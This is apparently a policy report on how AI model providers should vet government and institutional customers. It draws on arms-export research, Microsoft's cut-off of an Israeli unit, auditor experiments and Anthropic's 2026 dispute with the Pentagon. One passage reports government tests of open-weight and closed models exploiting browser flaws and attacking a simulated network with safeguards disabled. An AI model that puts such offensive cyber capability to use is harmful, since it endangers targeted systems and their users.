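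The provider would then have to rely on inspections, as arms exporters do. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates on-site inspection as highly effective for confirming the location of the chips that run these models. It gives a low effectiveness rating to comparing a customer's declared use with its line of business. Customers can also fool inspectors. American prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro had real servers smuggled to China and showed inspectors dummies with copied serial-number stickers.

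Resale is another obstacle. If a ministry gets a model through a cloud company, the cloud company may hold the account and the logs, and the developer may know little about who is using its model. American export rules for chips offer a partial answer. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia isn't responsible for what happens to its chips after resale unless it knows that the reseller intends to divert them. But it must ask questions when there are warning signs, and it can't protect itself by choosing not to look. A model developer could write a similar duty into its contracts with cloud companies and require them to pass on alerts.

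Privacy terms limit what even a direct supplier can see. Italy insisted on them when it refused to let Paragon check whether anyone had used Paragon's spyware against a journalist. Customers have good reasons to insist on such terms, since a hospital or a police force could hardly use a model if the provider's staff could read everything. Classifiers can scan requests without a person reading them, but someone eventually has to read the flagged ones to check for false alarms.

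Withdrawing access because of what the logs show does more harm when users depend on the model. The June 2026 shutdown of Anthropic's models showed that a broad suspension can affect many innocent users. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to frontier models is becoming part of national cyber defence, and they recommend that smaller states negotiate guarantees of access. Such a guarantee would protect a state from an arbitrary cut-off, but it would also protect a state that was misusing the model, unless the guarantee had an exception for misuse and someone other than that state decided when it applied.

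### How Microsoft came to cut off an Israeli unit

Microsoft's dealings with the Israeli military in 2025 show how a provider that sees little of its customer's work finds out about misuse. Early that year, the press reported that the military was using Microsoft's cloud and AI services in the war in Gaza, and employees complained. Microsoft interviewed dozens of employees, reviewed documents and hired an outside firm to investigate further. On 15 May, the company said it had found no evidence that the defence ministry had broken its terms or used its technology to harm people.

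On 6 August The Guardian published its more specific report about a military unit storing Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate and announced the withdrawal on 25 September.

Microsoft gained no new right to look inside the customer's files between May and September. The second review used only business records, as Smith told employees, and Microsoft presumably already had its figures on the ministry's storage in the Netherlands in May. But a large storage bill is normal for a defence ministry and looks suspicious only to someone who has been told what the stored data might be. Microsoft described the new allegations as "additional and precise", and their precision seems to be why the second review turned out differently.

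According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company acted on evidence that supported parts of The Guardian's report, and it gave the ministry a chance to show that its use complied with the terms. Acting without full proof is close to the "credible information" standard in Leahy vetting, but Microsoft added a right of reply.

By then the recordings had probably been moved. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes The Guardian's account that Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, appeared to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article. Intelligence sources told the newspaper that the unit planned to put the data on Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's request for comment. If this account is right, the data left weeks before the withdrawal, which came about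 seven weeks after the article. Microsoft could have frozen the account in August, but it would have been acting on a newspaper report three months after its own review had found nothing wrong.

Afterwards, Microsoft said it would strengthen its review of national security contracts before signing them, revisit them as the work changed, give staff clearer guidance and let them report concerns anonymously. It is also re-examining how it manages security clearances outside the United States. This could matter because an employee with a foreign clearance may know what a customer is doing but be forbidden to tell head office. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) relays reports that the head of Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary left after the investigation, and that investigators had asked whether Israeli staff felt divided loyalties. The published steps may help Microsoft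 hear about misuse earlier, but they include no new way to see what customers do.

### Do conditions change what recipients do?

Suppliers often hope that the threat of losing access will make recipients behave better. Only a few units had regained American aid under the Leahy laws by 2017, and readmission alone doesn't show that the ban caused any prosecution or that the unit behaved better later. The State Department cleared Israel's Netzah Yehuda Battalion on the basis of personnel departures and better training, which are much weaker remedies than prosecution.

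Governments may not know what they need to change, so a workshop account from USIP, the American peace institute, recommends that American staff abroad regularly tell their partners which units are barred, why, and how to fix the problem.

Colombia is a demanding test, because the State Department regarded it as the country where it applied the Leahy law most rigorously. Congress also required the Secretary of State to certify the country's progress on human rights. According to an Amnesty International memo to Congress, reported killings and disappearances by the Colombian armed forces still rose from 218 in 2004–05 to 267 the next year and 287 the year after. Security aid also rose, from about $1.5 billion in 2000–2003 to $2.5 billion in 2004–2007. The conditions evidently didn't stop the killing, though some of the increase in abuses may reflect better reporting, and the toll might have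 been higher without the conditions.

Dube and Naidu, in *Bases, Bullets, and Ballots*, used a stronger method to study the effects of American military aid in Colombia between 1988 and 2005. Washington may send more aid when violence gets worse, so the two could rise together even if aid had no effect. Because the aid went to army brigades at particular bases, Dube and Naidu could compare more than 900 municipalities to see whether violence rose more in those with a base when aid increased. For example, if attacks rose from two to five a year in places with bases and from one to two elsewhere, the increases would be three and one, and the study would associate the difference of two attacks a year with the aid.

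This comparison could still mislead if the United States increased aid because of trouble near the bases. Dube and Naidu therefore used US military aid to countries outside Latin America to isolate changes in Colombia's aid that were not caused by events in Colombia. For example, the United States increased military aid around the world after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The method works only if global increases in aid affected violence near Colombian bases solely through the aid Colombia received. If the same world events also led the Colombian army to change its tactics around its bases, the estimate would include some of the effect of that change.

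Dube and Naidu found that more aid led to more attacks by right-wing paramilitary groups in municipalities with bases, but had no significant effect on attacks by left-wing guerrillas. In election years it also led to more killings by paramilitaries, particularly where elections were competitive. It had no discernible effect on coca growing, although fighting drugs was one of the aid's stated purposes. If the aid had simply intensified the war, guerrilla attacks would probably have increased too. They think the most likely explanation is that soldiers shared weapons, transport or intelligence with the paramilitaries, a practice other researchers had documented.

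The study measures the effect of aid, not of the conditions attached to it, but it identifies a weakness in those conditions. An official vetting a brigade looks for abuses by the brigade, so a brigade that leaves the killing to a paramilitary group may have no abuses on its record. Similarly, an approved agency could keep to a provider's terms and still pass the model's results to an agency that the provider would have refused.

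In 2024, however, Defense Department officials told GAO that the Saudi command had become better over five years at planning air strikes and investigating possible violations. But the department was judging a force it had trained, and in 2026 GAO was still waiting for a full assessment.

In Guatemala, losing aid doesn't seem to have changed much. WOLA, a human rights group that works on Latin America, writes that the army misused the Jeeps again in 2021, against an indigenous community protesting a nickel mine. GAO treats this as an allegation that the Defense Department couldn't confirm. Guatemala had already lost the aid by then, so it had less to lose by misusing the Jeeps it still had. A provider that suspends a hosted model at least stops the recipient from using it.

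### If someone else will supply it

A supplier can always argue that refusing a customer is pointless because a competitor will take the order. One case that fits is Egypt, which signed a contract for 24 French Rafale fighters in February 2015, while the United States was still withholding some military aid. But Egypt might have bought them anyway, and the French jets did not help it maintain its American F-16s. To measure how often refused buyers turn to another supplier, researchers would need to compare what those buyers bought, and when, with the purchases of similar buyers who were not refused.

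Replacing a cloud service is much easier than replacing an air force, as Unit 8200's reported move to Amazon suggests. But whether a customer can find a replacement depends partly on other suppliers, who can also argue that the customer would go elsewhere if they refused it. If Microsoft and Amazon each kept a customer, assuming the other would accept that customer, neither would find out whether the assumption was true.

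The strength of the argument also depends on how easily an institution can find a substitute and how capable that substitute is. Suppose an institution that would misuse a model has a 70% chance of finding a substitute, and the substitute would let it do half as much harm. If refused, it would do, on average, 35% of the harm it could have done with the original, so refusal prevents 65%. Supplying the model would be better only if the provider's monitoring could prevent more than 65% of the harm. The same calculation applies to an honest institution, which would lose 65% of the benefit if the provider refused it. Good substitutes therefore reduce both the harm from mistaken refusals and the benefit of correct ones.

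For AI models, the obvious substitute is an open-weight model. In July 2026 British and American government testers compared Kimi K3, a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with the leading closed models. Woodward and Rogoyski report the results of two tests. One used 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. The other was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, and the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

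| | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Browser flaws it used to run any code it chose | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through the network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Attempts that got all the way through | 1 in 10 | 6 or 7 in 10 for the strongest |

The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so those models were closer to what a trusted-access customer gets than to what the public gets. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. An agency that a provider refused in July could therefore have downloaded a model that sometimes broke into a weakly defended network, but not one that could match the closed models on the hardest attacks. Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.2, and open-weight developers have presumably made progress too, so the gap may have widened or narrowed.

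The effect of refusal also depends on what the recipient wants to do. The gap in July was large for writing new attacks on well-defended software, and even a few months' delay would give defenders time to find and repair flaws first. An agency that wants to translate and sort intercepted phone calls needs much less capability, and an open-weight model is probably good enough already. Refusing that agency keeps the provider from taking part in the surveillance, but it may do little for the people being watched, and it leaves the provider with no log of what happens to them.

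## Does the wish to sell bias the assessment?

A supplier that expects a competitor to take the order anyway has a convenient reason to take it first. A reviewer may also ask a large customer fewer questions, or accept vaguer answers, without deciding to break a rule. The hypothesis is that when two applicants pose the same risk, a supplier is more likely to clear the one that will pay more.

The two applicants must also offer the same public benefit. A provider might reasonably accept more risk from an agency that defends a country's hospitals than from a marketing firm, and the agency may also pay more. Approving the agency would show bias only if the provider would have rejected it at a lower price.

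A researcher with a provider's full records, including refused applications, could compare approval rates for large and small contracts at the same level of risk. Without the refusals, the researcher could compare how often approved customers later misused the model. If the provider sets a lower bar for large customers, they should misuse it more often than small ones. This test can mislead, because many large customers may be very safe, and their good behaviour would hide a few reckless approvals.

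An experiment would test for this bias more cleanly. A provider could take 200 old applications, write a large contract value on a random half and a small one on the rest, and give them to reviewers who had never seen them. If the reviewers approved 75 of the 100 applications with large contracts and 60 of the 100 with small ones, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide only about 2% of the time. No AI company appears to have published such a test, so the best evidence comes from arms exports and from experiments on other private gatekeepers.

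### Who got Western weapons after the Cold War

In *The organized hypocrisy of ethical foreign policy*, Perkins and Neumayer (2010) studied the major weapons that France, Germany, Britain and the United States sent to developing countries from 1992 to 2004. All four governments promised in those years to consider human rights when they approved exports.

Perkins and Neumayer first estimated how various factors changed the odds that a country got any weapons from a given exporter in a given year. They then estimated how large a share of the exporter's weapons each recipient got. Their human rights scores ran from 1 (the rule of law prevails) to 5 (widespread torture and political murder), and their democracy scores from −10 to 10. They also allowed for each country's wealth, military capacity, armed conflicts and distance from the exporter.

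The table converts their first-stage estimates into odds. A figure of 2 means the odds of getting weapons doubled, and "ns" marks results that chance could easily explain.

| Difference between two countries | France | Germany | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights one step worse | 1.20 (ns) | 1.09 (ns) | 0.91 (ns) | 1.25 (ns) |
| More trade with the exporter, by 0.1% of the exporter's GDP | 1.71 | 0.83 (ns) | 1.36 | 1.97 |
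| Military alliance with the exporter | 2.2 (ns) | 9.1 | 13.7 | 3.4 |

Human rights made no detectable difference to who got weapons, but trade did for three of the four exporters. If two countries had the same human rights score but one had more trade with the United States by 0.1% of American GDP (roughly $9 billion a year in the late 1990s), that country had nearly twice the odds of getting American weapons.

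The estimates for human rights are too imprecise to prove that the exporters ignored them. The margin of error for Britain runs from a 40% fall to a 37% rise in the odds of receiving weapons for each step down the human rights scale. The evidence that abusive governments got more weapons is also weak. Among countries that received American weapons, each step down the scale went with a 28% larger share, but this result is significant only at the loosest of the usual thresholds. When Perkins and Neumayer compared the worst violators with all other countries, they found that the United States was more likely to arm the violators.

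Democracy had no clear effect on who got weapons, but it was associated with how much they got. A recipient that scored ten points higher for democracy got a 47% smaller share of French weapons and a 36% smaller share of British ones, but a 77% larger share of German ones. The evidence is strongest for the French result.

The trade figures fit the hypothesis, but they do not show that licensing officials were biased. Perkins and Neumayer counted deliveries, and a delivery needs a willing buyer as well as a licence. A country that already trades heavily with France may be more likely to want French aircraft. To separate demand from approval, researchers would need to know which orders each government refused.

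In earlier work, the political scientist Shannon Blanton found instead that after the Cold War the United States was less likely to sell arms to countries that abused human rights, although a country's record didn't affect how much it got once it had qualified. Her data covered agreements to sell, including small arms, whereas Perkins and Neumayer counted deliveries of major weapons. Perhaps the United States was stricter about small arms than about major weapons. Perkins and Neumayer point out that Blanton left out trade, alliances and military capacity, any of which might have changed her results, but they don't claim to have settled the disagreement.

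Newer studies treat the arms trade as a network, in which each sale can depend on other sales. *A Dynamic Separable Network Model with Actor Heterogeneity* (2018) finds that two countries are more likely to start trading arms, and to continue, when either has a larger economy. *Exploring Dependence Structures in the International Arms Trade Network* (2018) finds that since the Cold War the largest flows have gone to countries with high military spending, while alliances have had almost no effect on the amount. Both results suggest that weapons increasingly go to whoever can pay, but rich buyers also order more, regardless of how licensing officials judge them.

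The first of these network studies also found that, from the collapse of the eastern bloc until 2000, exporters became more reluctant to start supplying countries whose political systems differed from their own. A purely commercial account does not easily explain this, because a supplier interested only in payment would have had no reason to care about a buyer's political system.

### Germany broke vague rules and kept the clear one

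In *Economic Incentives and the Effectiveness of Nonproliferation Norms*, Schulze, Pamp and Thurner (2017) examined German exports of major weapons from 1953 to 2013. They used a Heckman selection model, which estimates whether a country gets weapons and how many it gets as two linked decisions. They are linked because something the researchers can't observe, such as a minister's friendship with a foreign government, could affect both.

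German arms exports often failed to meet the standards against arming countries at war or with serious human rights violations. But after 1990 Germany complied fully with multilateral arms embargoes. Schulze and colleagues blame the failures on ambiguous rules and on secrecy about how officials decide.

An embargo leaves officials nothing to interpret, and other governments can easily see a breach. A rule about "serious" violations requires interpretation, and an official who wants the sale to go ahead will tend to read it sympathetically. Reviewers at a model provider that promises to serve only agencies with "adequate" oversight have the same discretion. The provider could remove that discretion by listing countries and agencies it will never supply, but the list would be wrong about some of them.

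The wish to sell can bias an assessment without anyone taking a bribe. In *Arms, Exports, Influence*, Strobel examines whether the arms industry has diverted German export control from its original purpose of restricting sales. She uses the term "institutional corruption" for any systematic influence, legal or not, that makes an institution worse at its job. A licensing office that meets manufacturers every week and never meets the people living under the buyer's police could come to favor the manufacturers even if everyone in it acted in good faith.

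### What happened when researchers changed the money

Neither the trade figures nor the German record can isolate the effect of payment, because rich customers differ from poor ones in many ways. Two field experiments come closer to doing so.

Company-formation agents set up companies for clients, and international rules require them to establish who a company's real owner is. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as consultants and emailed more than 3,700 of these agents in 182 countries to ask for a confidential company. They varied the emails at random. Some mentioned the international rules, some suggested that the client had links to corruption or terrorism, and some offered to pay extra for secrecy.

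In nearly half of the replies, agents didn't ask for proper identification, and in 22% they asked for no identity documents at all. Mentioning the rules did not make agents more careful. Offering extra money made them less likely to demand certified documents, even though an offer to pay for secrecy is a warning sign that should have led to more questions.

The direction of this result probably carries over to AI better than its size does. An agent who sells one anonymous company to a stranger by email risks little, whereas a frontier provider could suffer a public scandal. The closest equivalent for an AI company would be a ministry that offers a larger contract if the provider agrees to keep no logs. Some ministries have good reasons to ask for that, which makes it easier for a salesperson to treat the request as routine.

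The second experiment tested a cure. In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting plants had to have an outside auditor measure their emissions, and each plant chose and paid its own. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this for a random half of 473 plants over two years, as they report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). For those plants:

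- the researchers assigned auditors at random;
- auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool;
- independent staff repeated some of the measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was 59%. Under the new one, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limits. The plants then reduced their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the old results can't have come only from dishonest firms.

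Gujarat's auditors depended on the plants they audited, and an AI provider's reviewers work for the company that wants the sale. In both cases a favourable finding brings in money, so a similar bias is plausible. The remedy is harder to apply to AI providers, because an engineer can measure a chimney's emissions again, but nobody can measure whether a police force will misuse a model next year. A second assessor can only check the facts behind the first assessment, such as whether a judge really approves each search.

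### What an AI company gains by saying yes

In July 2025 Wired published a leaked memo in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told staff that the company would seek investment from Gulf states. He accepted that this would probably enrich dictators. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He estimated that $100 billion or more in capital was available in the region, and thought Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without it.

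In the memo, Amodei also predicted that investors who might join future funding rounds would gain some soft power over the company, and that the largest sums might come with requests attached. He planned to see how much Anthropic could raise without agreeing to such requests, and to hold firm if investors made them. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested that September.

If a Qatari ministry applied for a restricted model, Anthropic's reviewers would be judging the government of one of the company's own shareholders. The investment isn't a sale, and it doesn't show that Anthropic would clear the ministry, but Amodei's plan relies on the company's resolve during that review. The reform in Gujarat worked because it removed the auditor's reason to please the plant, so it didn't depend on anyone's resolve.

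Single customers matter less to Anthropic's revenue than one might expect. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic reported revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026, more than twelve times the figure a year earlier. If it had received the full $200 million in that quarter, the contract would have made up about 1.2% of its revenue.

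More than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic over the previous year. A customer spending $100,000 a year supplies less than two millionths of the company's revenue at the third quarter's rate. Losing that customer would make almost no difference to Anthropic, but it would matter to a salesperson whose bonus depended on the account. Commercial bias could therefore be strong among the people who handle an application even if the company can easily afford to refuse the application. In their public accounts of trusted-access programmes, Anthropic and OpenAI don't say whether reviewers have sales targets or report to anyone who does.

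The wish to sell can also produce false refusals. If a thorough review of a foreign agency cost, say, $20,000 in staff time, a provider would readily spend that on a $5 million contract but probably not on a $5,000 one. It might then turn away a small public-health laboratory because nobody had time to clear it, while giving a large and riskier ministry a full review.

### What Anthropic told its investors

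Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, raising $81.3 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). A listed company has to tell investors what might reduce its profits, so Anthropic's disclosures to them show how it presents the cost of turning customers away.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated public benefit, the responsible development of AI. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company generally elects most of the board. The founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on other matters. This arrangement makes it hard for outside shareholders to force the company to accept a customer. But it doesn't specify when the company should refuse one,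 and *Anthropic IPO tests AI safety promises as profits loom* (Ortutay, 2026) reports experts' view that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society.

In the filing, Anthropic also acknowledges that it could lose sales. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) reports that safety assessments may lead the company to delay a model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) notes the filing's warning that new American rules could stop Anthropic from serving customers linked to China and so shrink its market. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes another warning, that the company's position on safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action".

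None of this shows that Anthropic regrets its restrictions, since lawyers list anything that might reduce revenue as a risk. But Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety because it wanted to sound as much like a normal business as possible. He also calculates that it had $131 billion on hand. Anthropic could therefore afford to refuse many customers, but investors who bought shares in what sounded like a normal business may not expect it to.

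### What refusals have cost

Anthropic has given up revenue to keep out companies under Chinese ownership, a ban it announced in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). In his February 2026 statement on the Pentagon dispute, Amodei wrote that cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party had cost Anthropic several hundred million dollars.

He didn't say over what period. Going by the company's own growth figure, its revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was less than $1.42 billion, or under $5.7 billion a year at that rate. A loss of $300 million would have been at least 5% of a year's revenue, which is a real sacrifice.

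This is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes put other aims above revenue, but weaker evidence about how it vets customers. The rule depended on ownership, so reviewers had little to interpret, and it matched American policy towards China. A harder test would be whether Anthropic refused a rich customer with poor oversight when the American government wanted that customer served.

NSO Group's figures are also evidence against the simplest version of the hypothesis, since the spyware deals it refused seem to have been much larger on average than the ones it accepted. If NSO had cared only about money, the refused deals should have been smaller. But the most repressive states may also place the largest orders, so NSO could have refused the worst of them and still been too lenient with other large buyers. Only a comparison of deals with the same risk rating would settle this, and NSO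 never published one.

### Pressure from the home government

A supplier's government may want a sale for reasons that have little to do with the supplier's profits. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Responsible business conduct in the arms sector* describes several. Governments depend on arms companies to equip their own forces, and senior officials often go on to work for those companies. Factories provide jobs in politicians' districts. Governments also use exports to strengthen allies and stop rivals from supplying them.

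These motives should produce different patterns of approvals. If profit drives approvals, they should follow the value of the contract, regardless of the buyer's alliances. Friendly governments should get approval even when the company earns little if alliances are the motive. Perkins and Neumayer found both patterns in American and British arms exports, with trade and alliances each separately raising the odds of a sale. But trade with a country benefits the whole economy as well as the arms maker, so the trade result may partly reflect what the government wanted.

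Blum (2019) shows why an arms company might listen to its own government more than to a foreign buyer. When a country's demand for defence spending rises by 1%, sales at its largest arms companies rise by up to 1.2%, while a 1% rise in exports of major weapons adds at most 0.2%. So losing an export order would usually hurt such a company less than losing favour with its own defence ministry.

AI companies sell mostly to private customers, but their governments can threaten those sales. Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for every lawful purpose, and in response the government designated it a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or cancel purchases, or demand extra contractual protection. After the June order that shut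 down Anthropic's strongest models, Fortune (2026) reported a commentator's view that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions in the same way.

Commercial pressure nearly always favours approval, but a government can push in either direction. Washington's June order made Anthropic cut off the EU's cybersecurity agency, which the company wanted to supply. Israeli officials reportedly pressed NSO to restart a Saudi contract that the company had paused. A supplier in NSO's position can't rely on its government's approval in place of its own assessment. The UN Working Group makes the same point about arms makers, which often argue that an export licence settles the matter. Under the UN's principles for business, a company is responsible for respecting human rights whether or not its government meets its own human rights obligations.

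### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The reforms in Gujarat have the best evidence, but the experiment tested them together, so nobody can say how much each would achieve alone. There are good reasons to think they depend on one another.

Suppose an outside assessor expects $100,000 of future work from a provider if it clears a doubtful applicant, and someone repeats one review in five. If the repeat always exposes a dishonest clearance, the penalty must be more than $500,000 to make dishonesty unprofitable on average. If the repeat exposes it only half the time, the penalty must be more than $1 million. If a pool instead pays a fixed fee and assigns the next job at random, the assessor gains almost nothing by pleasing the provider, so a modest penalty and a few repeat checks are enough.

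| Remedy | Evidence | Main difficulty in vetting AI customers |
|---|---|---|
| Outside assessors paid from a pool | One strong experiment, combined with other changes | Someone independent has to run the pool |
| Random assignment | The same experiment | Few assessors have the clearance to examine a secret agency |
| Repeat checks | The same experiment | They can verify facts but not forecasts |
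| A veto outside sales | No experiment; NSO's committee is a discouraging example | Everyone in the company gains from its growth |
| Published refusals | No experiment; outsiders learned from NSO's figures | The company chooses what to count and when to stop |

Providers would presumably have to fund the pool of assessors, but this needn't corrupt it as long as they can't choose their assessor or cut the fee after an unwelcome assessment. A trade association would be a poor choice to run the pool, because all its members want sales. Random assignment is most practical for ordinary laboratories and companies, which many people are qualified to assess. For an intelligence service, a country might have only a handful of suitable assessors, most of them former colleagues of the people they would be judging.

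A veto outside the sales team is easier to set up, but it does little good if insiders hold it, as they did at NSO. Sharma proposes conditions for a safety team's power to delay a model, and these would also suit a veto over customers. Someone must have explicit authority to stop a sale, and anyone who overrides that person must first record the reasons. The company must budget for the lost revenue, and managers who bypass the veto must face consequences.

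Sharma explains that at Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model's risk assessment is adequate. The board and the trust must also approve it if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that the model adds little to the risks from other companies' AI. It makes sense to require more approval when a company relies on this argument about competitors. A provider could apply the same rule to customers, so that nobody in sales could clear a doubtful ministry on the grounds that a rival would serve it anyway.

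Publishing refusals would at least let outsiders test for bias, if a company broke them down by risk rating and contract size. Suppose a provider cleared 90% of moderate-risk applicants with contracts above $1 million and 60% of those with smaller ones. It might have a good reason, such as greater public benefit from the larger customers, but it would have to explain the difference. The total number of refusals alone is much less useful, because a company can inflate it by counting applicants that never had a chance. NSO also showed how easily a company can drop the most useful numbers from a voluntary report, so a regulator or a contract would have to require those numbers every year.

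## Who is entitled to judge an institution's fitness?

Using independent assessors and publishing refusals could make a provider's decisions fairer, but a private company would still be making them. Critics would rather leave these decisions to the elected government that runs the agency, to the provider's home state, or to a new body independent of both. In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon brought some of these claims before judges.

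### What Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, on looser terms than ordinary customers. By January 2026 those terms allowed even offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

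Amodei told the Pentagon by email that Claude wasn't reliable enough for either use, a claim about the product that its maker is well placed to judge. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law doesn't address. That is partly a view about what American law should forbid, which a company has no special standing to decide.

On 24 February the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic that the Pentagon had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave the company three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or compel it under the Defense Production Act, an emergency law. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with it. NTD's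 *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has said it doesn't intend to use Claude for either restricted purpose. If so, the dispute was mostly about who had the right to rule out those uses.

Hegseth made the designation under two laws, and the courts have split over it, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports.

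| | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| The risk it covers | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system | Any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
| Ruling | 27 August: designation struck down | 25 September: designation upheld, 2–1 |
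| Did the government punish Anthropic for its views? | Yes | No, it excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term |

The San Francisco judge, Rita Lin, also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She found that Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter a model or shut it down once the Pentagon had it. The two restrictions existed only in writing. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency had vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret clearance. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, a senior official emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

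The Washington majority found a risk that did not depend on a hidden switch. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes its reasoning that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. The majority held that good intentions make no difference under the 2018 law. It had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

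Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree. Until it does, an American provider that insists on a limit the Pentagon dislikes risks being excluded from the Pentagon's systems, including those run by contractors. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

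### The provider, because it answers for its own part in the harm

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights provide the main argument for letting the company decide. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in 2011. They aren't a treaty, but they are the usual standard for what a company owes to people its business affects. Under them, a company that causes or contributes to an abuse should stop and help put things right. If a customer commits the abuse and the company is linked to it only through its product, the company should use whatever influence it has over the customer, and consider ending the relationship if that fails.

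A provider that tuned a model to help a police force identify protesters from phone records would be contributing to an abuse, even if a statute allowed the work. If the police used a general model for the same purpose without telling anyone, the provider would at least be linked to the abuse. It would also have considerable influence, since it could suspend the account.

Allison-Hope and Levine (2026), both consultants on business and human rights, apply the principles to the Pentagon's demand in *AI and the Dangerous Fiction of ‘All Lawful Use’*. They argue that national law can fall short of international standards, citing Section 702, an American statute under which agencies collect large amounts of Americans' data through warrantless surveillance of foreigners abroad. They add that a government may show that it doesn't mean to obey even its own laws, and cite, among other evidence, the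 dismantling of a Pentagon centre for protecting civilians. They also argue that a company that accepts "all lawful use" in Washington will find it harder to refuse the same terms to a worse government.

The point about governments that ignore their own laws supports vetting institutions, because a provider that accepts an institution's promise to stay within the law has judged that institution, intentionally or not.

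The best reply is that the principles give a company a duty but don't appoint anyone to check its judgment. The company is expected to give people harmed by its business a way to complain, but a ministry it wrongly refuses has no such route. The standards also leave much to interpretation. In *Who Governs the Machine?*, a report for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, Fried asks what counts as a weapon and when a human is meaningfully "in the loop". If each provider answers these questions for itself, a military operation could comply with one provider's policy and break another's. Providers also have a financial stake in the answers.

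This reply weakens the company's claim to be a good judge of states, but it doesn't remove the duty. If a provider has strong evidence that a police force will use its model to find and torture dissidents, a government's approval of the sale doesn't make supplying the model acceptable. The provider therefore needs to be free to withhold its own product, whoever else has a say.

### An elected government, because voters can remove it

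Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, supported the Pentagon in court. Thayer (2026) accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a company that takes on critical military work and then keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

Fried adds that legislatures, courts and military authorities decide what force a democracy may use, and that citizens can challenge or replace them, whereas nobody elected a software supplier. In Fried's view, a supplier that can suspend its service in a crisis, on its own reading of a contract, has some of the authority that belongs to commanders and elected leaders. This is true even if its restrictions are sensible, because the same power would let the next supplier impose foolish ones.

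Two episodes made the worry concrete. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Amodei, testified that in December 2025 Anthropic had proposed that the Pentagon call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. An Anthropic executive also questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad, which the press reported was the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic called this a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. Even so, a commander planning a raid would not want to depend on calling Anthropic for an exception.

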